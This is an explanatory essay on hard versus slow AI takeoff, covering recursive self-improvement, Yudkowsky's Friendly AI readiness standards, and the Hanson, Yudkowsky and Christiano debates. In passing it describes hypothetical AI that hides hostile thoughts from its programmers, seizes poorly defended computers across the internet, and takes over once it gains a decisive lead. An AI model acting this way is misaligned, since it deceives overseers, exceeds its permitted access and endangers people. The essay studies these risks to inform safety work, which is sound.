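# Hard AI takeoff and whether safety work can be finished before it

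## What is a hard takeoff, and what would have to be ready before it?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond any human's. A hard, or fast, takeoff lasts days, weeks or months, which is too short for institutions to respond as it happens. A soft, or slow, takeoff lasts years or decades, and weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones exist. The difference matters mainly because of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what people want, which nobody has finished for systems much more able than humans. Researchers could continue that work as systems improved over a twenty-year takeoff, but in a three-week takeoff they would largely have to rely on whatever they had at the start.

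### Duration, continuity and size

The best-known scale of durations comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measures the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning intelligence radically beyond the human level. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. The scale has no category for a takeoff of three weeks. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had called a takeoff of "months or years" slow and one of "weeks or hours" hard. An eighteen-month takeoff is therefore slow on Yudkowsky's scale and moderate on Bostrom's, and many people today would call it fast.

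The endpoints of a takeoff are also poorly defined. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls both "very slippery" and notes that, as a result, people who expect human-level AI within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect afterwards look longer than it is.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2018 using economic growth to judge takeoff speed instead. On his test, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Both rates are far above present growth. At 3 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied a general version of the test to rough estimates of world output since prehistory.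 In this version, a takeoff is fast if output doubles in n years with no earlier doubling in 4n years or less. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow, and he found only two candidates for a fast takeoff, which were a doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one that coincides with the beginning of agriculture.

A takeoff can be continuous and still be hard. It is continuous when each system is only somewhat better than the last, and discontinuous when there is a capability jump, a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicted for that interval. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares a continuous but hard takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where neighbouring points differ little in height but you still wouldn't want to ski down. For example, suppose each new system is 10 percent better than its predecessor on some measure and takes one day to build the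 next. After 50 days, the newest system scores about 117 times as high as the first.

Christiano's "slow" refers to this kind of smoothness, and it is less reassuring than it sounds. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output starts at 1/81, four years before it catches up. The yearly totals are then 1.01, 1.04, 1.11, 1.33 and 2. That is slightly less than a doubling in four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would make it a full one. In the next year AI output rises from 1 to 3, and the total doubles from 2 to 4. The takeoff counts as slow because the four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling, yet three years before the total reached 4, an observer would have seen an economy growing at about 7 percent. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe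 even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff could even arrive sooner than a jumpy one, since moderately capable AI would already be contributing to AI development.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI ability scales fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but makes no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems begin to supply the research effort, that effort rises sharply. Ability may then increase almost abruptly over calendar time, even though it still scales smoothly with effort.

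Size is how far ability rises before growth flattens out, and arguments that the rise would be quick do not establish how large it would be. A rise that took one weekend and stopped at the level of an excellent human scientist would be fast and small. A rise that reached vastly superhuman ability in the same weekend would pose a very different safety problem, because a method that keeps a slightly superhuman system in check may fail on a vastly superhuman one.

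Other properties of a takeoff can also vary independently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), adds concentration, meaning whether one actor ends up with much more powerful AI than everyone else. A takeoff can be fast and still follow the existing trend, with several developers at about the same level. AI's capabilities can also grow well before its effects on the world do. Cotra describes a classic fast-takeoff view on which AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. On that view, Christiano's test could produce a result too late to be useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that some forecasters are particularly concerned about the same pattern, in which AI progresses quickly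 inside laboratories but spreads slowly outside them, so outsiders would see little until a company decided to deploy.

### The feedback loop

Most expectations of a hard takeoff rest on an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. This loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better, is now called recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly to include an AI that edits its own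 files, an AI that builds a new system from scratch, and cases where humans still do nearly all the work. An intelligence explosion is narrower. It is an acceleration, driven by this loop, that packs years of AI progress into months or less.

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because a machine that can design a better one might make only a small improvement or take a long time to do it. If the first round adds 10 points of ability, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the improvement continues forever but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Ord therefore counts loops that fizzle out as recursive self-improvement too. Whether the gains grow or shrink from round to round depends on the returns to AI research, which can be modelled mathematically.

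Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People quote that condition less often. It relies on the machine to solve the control problem and assumes the hard part is already done, since the machine's advice on control would be worth having only if the machine were already somewhat trustworthy.

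### What "ready" means

Yudkowsky made the first book-length attempt to say what must be in place before a hard takeoff. He called the goal Friendly AI, an AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, and split the task of building one into three problems. These are getting the AI to make a given decision correctly (content), to learn what the correct decisions are (acquisition), and to want to learn them (structure).

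A medical AI might have a patient who refuses a treatment that would save her life. The right content lets the AI handle this case correctly. Acquisition lets it question people about their reasons and work out what to do in cases nobody listed. Structure makes it treat its present view of the case as possibly mistaken. To provide this structure, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI hold hypotheses about what friendliness is, each with a probability, instead of a fixed definition of its goal, and that it treat its programmers' statements as evidence. This would give the AI a reason to accept correction, which it would have reason to resist if its goals were right by definition.

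Yudkowsky thought structure was the part specific to AI safety. He thought acquisition was probably harder, but that anyone who built an AI clever enough to need friendliness would have had to solve much of it anyway. He considered content the least important, because an AI that can learn and wants to learn will correct most mistakes in it.

The text sets two standards for what must be ready before a hard takeoff. The lower one applies as soon as a hard takeoff is "even remotely possible". The AI must know where to look for more information if one begins, and must hold off from drastic action until things settle. The higher standard is for a takeoff that would probably go well, and it requires the AI to be capable of open-ended discovery about what friendliness is and open-ended improvement to the design of its own goal system. So structure and the capacity for acquisition have to be finished,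 while content needs only a sound start. Neither standard requires a full written account of human values, though Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get the structure right without strong and specific ideas about content.

Yudkowsky argued that the point at which a hard takeoff becomes possible depends on how much computing power the AI has and how well it rewrites its own code, and has "no link whatsoever" to how much safety work anyone has done. His example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat whose rules could modify other rules, including the rules that did the modifying. Eurisko did not take off, and by 2001 it seemed absurd to think that it might have. But Yudkowsky argued that when Lenat switched it on, the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had regarded the program as a risk. The physicists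 of the Manhattan Project, by contrast, wrote a paper to check that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

Much of the engineering in the 2001 text has dated. It pictures a goal system that programmers write and the AI can read, whereas developers now train neural networks, whose goals appear nowhere in the code. The questions carry over better than the answers do. A developer today needs to settle what the system should aim at, and needs methods that instil this and tests that show the methods worked. Call these finished results the safety content. (The phrase is wider than Yudkowsky's "content", which covers only the correct decisions and the knowledge behind them.)

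The safety work needed for a system of a given ability must be finished before that system runs, so each level of ability has its own deadline. In a slow takeoff the deadlines are years apart, and developers can meet them one at a time. DeepMind's plan relies on working in stages like this. If ability grows smoothly with inputs, its safety methods only have to withstand the next most capable systems, rather than arbitrarily capable ones. In a hard takeoff the deadlines are so close together that they are nearly one date. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016) considers the limiting case, in which nobody can adjust the AI once takeoff begins and the outcome depends entirely on the initial design.

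Calendar time is only a proxy for how much safety work can be done during a takeoff. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff by the alignment work that humanity could do between human-level AI and superintelligence. If new tools made every safety researcher 100 times as effective, a four-day takeoff would allow more than a year's worth of work at today's pace. This measures what matters, but nobody knows how much work alignment requires, so nobody can say whether a year's worth would be enough. The same tools would also speed up capabilities research. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to accelerate AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's ability to understand and respond.

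Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was the most likely scenario, but his case for preparing for one did not depend on that. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is prudent to assume light traffic, while its engineer is prudent to assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Safety work is engineering in this sense. The weakness of this argument is that preparing for the worst case takes people and time away from existing problems. Yudkowsky replied that conservative design "may not cost as much as you expect", but this was more a hope than an estimate.

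### Having a solution, knowing that it works, and getting it adopted

A developer could have an alignment method that is good enough and be unable to distinguish it from one that is not. Yudkowsky advised assuming that an AI's thinking is opaque and that it would probably succeed if it tried to hide hostile thoughts. He considered the work done only when the programmers could think of nothing that would significantly improve the system's friendliness, and of no feasible test that they would expect to catch a remaining catastrophic error.

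Engineers usually gain confidence in a system by running it and fixing what breaks. The readiness condition rules out this test, the most informative one, because the safety work has to be complete before the system runs. The evidence must come from weaker systems, along with an argument that the results carry over. In a continuous takeoff, the previous, slightly weaker system is a decent stand-in. After a capability jump it may not be, and Ord adds that bigger jumps per release would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that intermediate systems do. A continuous takeoff therefore makes it easier to tell whether safety methods will work, even if it is too short to help much with finding them.

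Adoption is a separate problem, because one laboratory's solution gives no protection against a system that another laboratory runs without it. Yudkowsky expected commercial developers to be reluctant to adopt safety measures. He recommended a reduced programme for those with a serious chance of reaching superhuman AI: keep the structure one step ahead of need, and implement the tenth of the content that does nine-tenths of the job. He also wanted to hire what he called a Friendship Evangelist, who would sign any confidentiality agreement a rival project asked for and help it build in the safety features. He wrote that a commercial project that had done only the reduced version and found itself in a hard takeoff would have "a lot of work to do". It could try to hold its AI back while the programmers caught up, but he allowed that this "might simply be impossible".

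## Why would ability rise suddenly rather than gradually?

Developers have to finish safety work before a takeoff only if AI could improve too fast for them to keep up, and theorists disagree about what would cause that. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to cross a threshold and then become far more capable than everything else within weeks or hours. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expects many firms to advance together through small improvements. Christiano expects AI to speed up its own development, but only after people have built slightly weaker systems that are already changing the economy.

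### Reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky's case starts from the difference between spending income and reinvesting it. *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post he wrote during the 2008 debate, uses the example of a bond. A 100-dollar bond at 5 percent pays out 250 dollars over fifty years if its owner spends the payments. If she uses them to buy more bonds, her holding grows to about 1,150 dollars. Natural selection built the human brain, but the brain did not then redesign natural selection. Science builds on earlier science, but scientists work with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would reinvest its gains in the process that produced them.

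How far AI self-improvement goes depends on how much each improvement helps in finding the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron gives rise to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it gives rise to fewer. In Fermi's reactor this average, called k, reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products. With the same k and no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an intelligence explosion would likewise depend both on how much each improvement helps in finding the next and on how long it takes to put each improvement to use.

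If k were well below 1 for AI, then even if engineers built a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, millions of copies would accomplish little more than one, because the easy discoveries would be gone. A k slightly above 1 would give growth like the world economy's, though perhaps much faster. A hard takeoff needs a k far above 1 and short delays. Yudkowsky offered the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

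He also listed what a hard takeoff has to assume, and it is useful to ask what would happen if each assumption failed:

- The AI can make large gains by doing better computer science than its human inventors. If it can make only small ones, the improvements peter out.
- Those gains require only computing power that the AI already has or can get quickly. If every round needs a new chip factory, the takeoff moves at the speed of construction.
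- The AI can keep reinvesting until it is far better than humans at solving problems. If the gains run out early, the rise is fast but small.
- The AI can turn this advantage into power over the physical world, starting from today's technology. If it can't, its ability may soar while little changes outside the computer.

Yudkowsky argued, without trying to calculate k, that a gradual takeoff would require a coincidence. A process that feeds back on itself should either fizzle or explode, because only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would keep its growth at a pace people could follow.

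In the comments under the post, one reader objected that the equation for compound growth allows any growth rate, so it can't show whether takeoff would be fast or slow. Another, Phil, asked how somebody who thought quantitative prediction impossible could rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky answered that you can estimate the size of a target without predicting the path of the thing that might hit it. He argued that human timescales are a small part of all possible timescales, so an AI will probably be either much slower or much faster. Phil replied that an AI does not start from a random speed, because humans do all the early work, perhaps for many years, and for some time afterwards the AI still relies on the human economy for parts. This seems right about the start of the process, but it leaves open what happens once AI does most of the work, which is the period Yudkowsky cared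 about.

A commenter named luzr doubted that an AI could usefully edit itself. Luzr suspected that the program would be small and already well optimised, and that the mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections, too tangled for the AI to understand. This describes today's neural networks better than Yudkowsky's picture of an AI rewriting its source code does. But it does not stop repeated self-improvement, because an AI could still build a better successor, as luzr granted. Another commenter added that it makes no difference whether the AI regards the successor as itself. Each round of improvement would then take as long as it takes to produce a new system.

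### The evidence from human evolution

Nobody in 2008 could observe an AI improving itself for long, so Yudkowsky looked at evolution, the only process known to have produced human intelligence. On his rough dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took 1.8 million. If intelligence becomes steadily harder to improve, the second step should have taken much longer than the first.

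He admitted that those fossils are arbitrary markers, but he had two better arguments. The first is about energy. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets a smaller brain do the same thinking. If more thinking were worth little, the brain should then shrink, just as a household that already has enough light uses less electricity when its bulbs become more efficient. Our ancestors' brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better brain algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. The second argument is about competitors. If returns had fallen sharply, our ancestors would have spent a very long time on their last few improvements, and other species should nearly have caught up, but none did.

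Selection for intelligence may have been stronger towards the end of brain evolution, so equal stretches of time may contain very unequal amounts of selection. Yudkowsky agreed that this selection had probably intensified, but he thought the mathematics limited how misleading the timeline could be. The chance that a beneficial mutation spreads through a population is about twice its advantage. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance, and needs about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. A mutation with a much smaller advantage usually vanishes. So if each improvement to the brain had become nearly worthless, evolution would have stalled. He allowed an exception if everyone wanted to mate with whoever seemed slightly cleverer, because small gains in intelligence could then have brought large gains in offspring.

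In a 2008 post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson calls the fourfold difference in brain size "far from sufficient" to show that returns had not diminished. A more specific worry is that humans owe much of their success to language, which lets knowledge accumulate over centuries, and a species can cross that threshold only once. If sharing knowledge explains most of the gap between what chimpanzees and humans have achieved, that gap is weak evidence about what a further increase in intelligence would bring. Yudkowsky replied that humans may be only just past the threshold, since people exchange words while AI systems could copy entire skills. He also gave the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot, and the fossil record can't show which view is right.

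Even if ability rose suddenly in our ancestors, that would not imply a sudden rise in AI. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that chimpanzees are much worse than humans at science and technology because natural selection had hardly favoured those abilities. Once the abilities became useful to our ancestors, many easy improvements were available. AI developers aim at useful abilities from the beginning, so they should make the easy improvements as they go. Yudkowsky had considered a similar possibility in *Hard Takeoff*, that the last change that made us human was one of motivation, such as more curiosity. In that case, he wrote, AI need not show the same jump, but it would be more effective in its early stages than human evolution suggests.

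The evidence from evolution also has to apply to engineering. Engineers can plan ahead and evolution cannot, which is why freely rotating wheels are common in machines and very rare in organisms. Yudkowsky concluded that each step should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, but this does not determine the steps' relative difficulty. He imagined engineers who needed 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach modern humans. He said this was possible but would astonish him, because the two species share nearly all of their brain architecture. He also accepted that the comparison is weaker for AI that reaches human-level results by a very different route, as chess programs do.

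Finally, the improvements must continue past the human level. Yudkowsky saw no reason for progress to become much harder at exactly the level our species happened to reach. He noted that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and that our neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second. His argument makes a barrier at the human level unlikely, but it does not establish how fast AI would move beyond it.

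### Insights and idle hardware

High returns can produce a steady acceleration with no visible break. Yudkowsky also expected breaks, and thought the most important would come when AI could do AI theory. An AI might tinker with its own code for years with modest results. It could take over its own improvement only once it was able to rewrite the standard textbook on AI, and he expected the real explosion at about that point. This requires less than Good's ultraintelligent machine, because an AI could be excellent at computer science and still be poor at persuading people. In 2013, his median guess was that a takeoff would need much more than a program that optimises other programs, and significantly less than a fast von Neumann running in parallel.

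For this to cause a jump, the skills of an AI researcher have to arrive more or less together. But they might arrive one at a time, with AI taking over writing code, then running experiments, and only much later choosing which ideas to try. Each step would speed up research, and people would see it happening. In 2008, one reader of *Hard Takeoff* predicted a "more gently-sloping" process if humans added cognitive skills one by one. Christiano makes the same objection about the feedback loop, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is very good at it.

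The other source of a sudden rise is a hardware overhang, when the world has more computing power than AI software can use. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It looks stuck until it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds profitable work and rents more machines. If it gets 10,000 times as much computing power but uses it so badly that it improves itself only 10 times as fast, the changes take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement to its code also runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so each one does more to help find the next. Adding uranium to a pile works in the same way, because each neutron hits more atoms even though the atoms behave as before.

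Biological evolution had nothing similar. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while an AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Yudkowsky described a subtler overhang in speed. Processors in 2008 already ran at about two billion cycles per second, while a neuron fires roughly a hundred times per second. If somebody found out how to do high-grade thinking on such chips, it might run far faster than human thought from the first day. He also suspected that people don't learn all they could from the experimental data they already have, so a better reasoner might make discoveries without waiting for new experiments.

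All of this depends on spare hardware being both available and useful. Poor software gains little from more hardware. Yudkowsky, for example, did not fear Cyc, a project that tries to give a computer common sense through hand-written facts, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. The hardware must also not be in use already. If AI developers already train and run their systems on nearly all the chips they can afford, a new system has much less to expand into, though better algorithms would still get more out of the same chips.

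The overhang also matters for when to build advanced AI. If chips pile up while software lags, a late breakthrough can spread onto more hardware than an early one. This gives some support to building sooner, in small steps. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to state the strongest case for that combination and finds it stronger than its authors had expected. But an earlier start leaves fewer years to finish safety work before the first dangerous system.

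### Hanson's reply: many small pieces, widely shared

Hanson expects growth to speed up again. By his count, it has suddenly done so about four times, with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. In 2008 he inferred from the spacing of these events that another speedup could come within a century. The transition would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then double every week to a month. Most people would call that a very fast takeoff, but Hanson doubts it would be local. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of a local takeoff, in which a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big innovation in AI architecture and races ahead.

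Hanson's main historical example is Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart understood this idea earlier and in more detail than almost anyone else. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at making tools, and it dispersed after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks Engelbart had the key insights but lacked the "thousands of small insights" that a large community of builders and users gathers over time, and that a demonstration of modern software would not have helped him much.

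Hanson still held this view in 2019, when he argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that most innovation consists of many small advances and a few bigger ones, and that citation counts show no field in which a handful of papers dominates progress. *How Different AGI Software* argues that if general AI resembles other software, a great many people across many teams and firms will build it and share much with each other, and no firm will be very far ahead. Anyone who predicts a local explosion therefore has to explain why general AI should differ from other software.

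Yudkowsky argues that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better tools helped his team a little, but they did not make anyone's brain larger, faster or better designed. Yudkowsky considers the human brain a better precedent, since it let one species take over. He also expected one large mind to do things that many small ones could not. Four chimpanzees are not equivalent to a human, and a thousand scientists exchanging papers are not equivalent to one who has read them all and can connect their contents directly.

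Hanson then asked whether Yudkowsky's theory fits history. Yudkowsky had written that most inventions leave the process of invention unchanged, and that everything speeds up when a rare one, such as sex, writing or science, changes that process. Hanson replied that the big accelerations in human history came with farming and industry. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Scientific thinking turned up in many places without starting an industrial revolution. To Hanson, the accelerations seemed to come from accumulated know-how about plants and animals, and later from networks of specialists. Yudkowsky said that Hanson was overinterpreting him. Hanson's next question was harder to answer. He asked why anyone should expect such a change to cause the next acceleration if such changes had not caused the past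 ones.

#### Would improvements stay with one project?

A large advance creates a large gap between competitors only if the leader keeps it. Hanson listed factors that affect the gap, including how much information leaks, whether competitors use common standards, and whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or on many small ones. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added other factors, including how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself.

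They disagreed about where AI falls on it. Yudkowsky compared national economies with species. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees did not catch up with our ancestors, because the genes behind better brains never crossed into their population. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to be more like the separate species. Their designs differed so much that code from one would be of little use in another, and the leaders would keep their best ideas secret. Above all, very high returns would make even a short lead decisive. A project seven days ahead might gain enough in that time to shut its rivals down.

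Such an AI would also have little reason to share. In the debate, Yudkowsky illustrated this with made-up payoffs for an AI that does not care about people and has just gained a decisive lead. It would get 10 for trading and 1,000 for taking over. Hanson answered that people can frame any new technology as a winner-take-all contest, and that fearing such a contest can cause one, because each side stops sharing when it expects the other to stop. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen with some technologies, probably including molecular nanotechnology. But he thought AI had steeper steps, so one participant could pull far ahead even after everybody had shared what they knew. Hanson said he had not yet seen the argument for this.

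By 2013 Yudkowsky had become somewhat more open to the ecological scenario, in which many AIs trade improvements. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because programmers shared their algorithms, and Hanson had argued that successful AI designs would come to resemble one another. These points moved him "significantly toward thinking that the ecological scenario is not completely unthinkable", though he still leaned towards a single winner.

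Who needs the safety work depends on whether one project pulls ahead or many AIs advance together. In a local takeoff, the leading project must have it. If many AIs advance together, as in Hanson's scenario, having one safe AI among them helps somewhat, but somebody still has to solve the technical problem before the group takes off. That scenario also doesn't guarantee humans time. Improvements that spread easily between AIs would be hard to transfer to a human brain, so people could fall behind the whole group at once.

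#### What counts as evidence?

Hanson compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to a start-up's business plan in which sales are flat for a while and then shoot up. The founders study many models of demand, find that in nearly all of them demand grows either much slower or much faster than the interest rate, and conclude that they have a fair chance of making billions. Hanson objected that they are treating a share of the models as a probability, when very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. He also argued that feedback loops are common. Cheaper transport allows more specialisation, which improves transport, yet the economy does not explode. Yudkowsky replied that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, have succeeded on that scale. He added that human organisations run into taxes, regulation, poor incentives and trouble with scale, which a single mind would largely avoid.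 Hanson answered that any mind faces diminishing returns because it takes the easiest gains first.

A disagreement about method lay behind this. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that hundreds of researchers had tested, mostly in the economics of growth. Yudkowsky thought those ideas described a world in which the researchers themselves never change. He asked Hanson whether chips would still have improved on the same schedule if computers could run a human-level researcher in real time by 1970 and the researchers improving the chips were running on them. Hanson offered a model in which machines supply labour. Yudkowsky objected that it made workers cheaper and more numerous but never faster, and Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat speed separately. The choice of historical comparison is no easier to settle because, as Yudkowsky complains in a passage that appears in *Foom Debate,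 Again*, everyone has a different one. Economists have since built formal growth models that make these assumptions explicit, but the models still need numbers that Hanson and Yudkowsky could not supply in their 2008 debate.

### Christiano's reply: a slightly worse system comes first

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be software copies of scanned human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain scanning, which makes that part of his position less relevant. It describes Christiano as the person who took over the case for gradual change, and Christiano's version does not depend on brain scans.

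The argument for a gradual rise has two steps. First, a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly less intelligent AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one. Second, that earlier AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the later one would bring. On this view, by the time the most powerful AI arrives, companies will have sold its predecessors, governments will have worried about them, and safety researchers will have studied them.

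The first step is hard to deny in some form. The second holds only if usefulness rises fairly smoothly with ability and people have time to put each system to work. If a new generation arrives every week, the slightly worse system will have existed, but hardly anyone will have used it.

In a slow takeoff, AI has large effects well before superintelligence arrives, but superintelligence need not arrive later than in a fast one. For example, two forecasts might both put superintelligence twenty years away. In the fast one, the economy grows normally for nineteen years and AI then transforms it within months. In the slow one, AI doubles world output between years fourteen and eighteen, so AI in year eighteen is far more powerful than in the fast forecast.

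In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that he did not feel he really understood the opposing view. Yudkowsky gave him a detailed account of it in September 2021, going through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in an online chat and then discussing it with him. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, published the exchange.

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's description of "slow" takeoff misled readers. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today, than people who expect a fast one. Both descriptions can be correct, because Christiano fixes the date of superintelligence and counts backwards, while Yudkowsky counts forwards from the present. The number of years from now and the amount of warning both matter for planning safety work, but "slow" describes only the amount of warning.

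Yudkowsky also argued that ability can jump even when a slightly worse system came first. Most breakthroughs have such a predecessor in hindsight, but it may not have excited anybody or persuaded a board to spend $100 million on a larger version. A system with nineteen of the twenty necessary ideas also need not have 95 percent of the ability. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which added a fairly small number of new ideas to existing techniques and still broke the trend in how well programs played. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky overestimated the size of that jump. He also expected jumps to become rarer as more people and money enter a field, because somebody will already have taken the steps in between.

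#### Could the economy look normal until the end?

Yudkowsky's most important objection for anyone hoping for a warning was about economic output. He was willing to predict that the four-year doubling of output in Christiano's test would not come before the one-year doubling, as long as an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point, that the test works only if someone can put a dollar value on what AIs build for themselves after wiping out humanity.

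Economic output might stay close to its trend for ordinary reasons. A company can have software that designs better houses and still need planning permission to build them. Hospitals, banks and courts adopt new tools slowly, and some rules forbid them to leave a decision to a machine. If AI goes from moderately useful to vastly superhuman faster than these institutions can change, most of the economic effect won't have time to appear.

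Christiano's answer relies on incentives. If AI systems could already earn enormous profits, the economy would stay normal only if investors and companies left those profits unclaimed for years. He expected them to spend heavily on deploying those systems and building the next one, with visible results. This argument is most convincing for work that is done on computers and can be sold straight away, such as programming, and less so for construction or medicine, which make up a good part of world output. AI could therefore dramatically change software companies and AI research well before national statistics showed much.

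Visible effects would not ensure a useful response, either. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid when discussing the hope that governments will take the danger seriously. Governments did react to the pandemic, but not in the way that people who had long worried about pandemics would have, and they never considered many of the measures those people wanted.

### Which of these premises could events test?

Several of the disagreements are about things people can observe before a takeoff. If Hanson is right about small insights, systems that beat the earlier trend should do so mostly through larger budgets and many minor changes, and seldom through one new idea. If he is right about sharing, competitors should soon match each advance by the leading developer. A lead that keeps widening, especially while the leader uses its own AI for research, would support Yudkowsky's view. Surveys of AI chip ownership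 and use can show how much hardware is idle. As AI takes over parts of AI research, developers can measure whether the research speeds up in steps, as Christiano expects, or hardly at all until AI gains the last essential skill.

World output is a less useful test than it seems. If it doubled in four years, that would be strong evidence for Christiano's view, but years of normal growth would be only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's, because everyone in the dispute expects normal growth while AI is still weak.

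The premise Yudkowsky's argument relies on most is also the hardest to test in advance, because he predicts smooth progress below a threshold. Evidence can still count against it to some degree. Yudkowsky accepted that researchers keep building programs that search further or more cleverly than any before them, and that none had set off an intelligence explosion. He concluded that any particular next advance had much less than a 50 percent chance of setting one off, but that the chance of one of them doing so over the coming decades was much higher.

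## How long has AI taken to pass from below human to above human performance?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect AI to pass quickly through the range of human ability because they think that range is narrow. Developers would then have little time to test safety methods on AI of roughly human ability. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* points out that the width of the range determines how much time separates AI able to affect the economy from AI able to threaten human survival. AI has already crossed the human range on some individual tasks, so people can check Yudkowsky and Bostrom's prediction against records.

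### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* draws intelligence as a long line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the last two very close together. Most people instead picture a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky argues that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and differ at most by minor genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006, he said that Einstein should be way off on the right. Bostrom sided with Yudkowsky in *Superintelligence*, as Brundage (2015) notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*.

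The essay is mostly about how much more intelligent than Einstein something could be. Predicting how fast AI will improve also requires assuming that if two brains have nearly the same design, an engineer who can build one can soon build the other. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this assumption. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix. Somebody whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour can't conclude that it will soon match the fastest rocket car, because she doesn't have the rocket car's design. Similarly, a person with a severe cognitive impairment has nearly all of the design of a genius's brain, but an AI that gets the same test score as that person does not. Grace adds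 that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet when AI overtook dead people long ago, nobody took this as a sign that it would soon overtake living ones.

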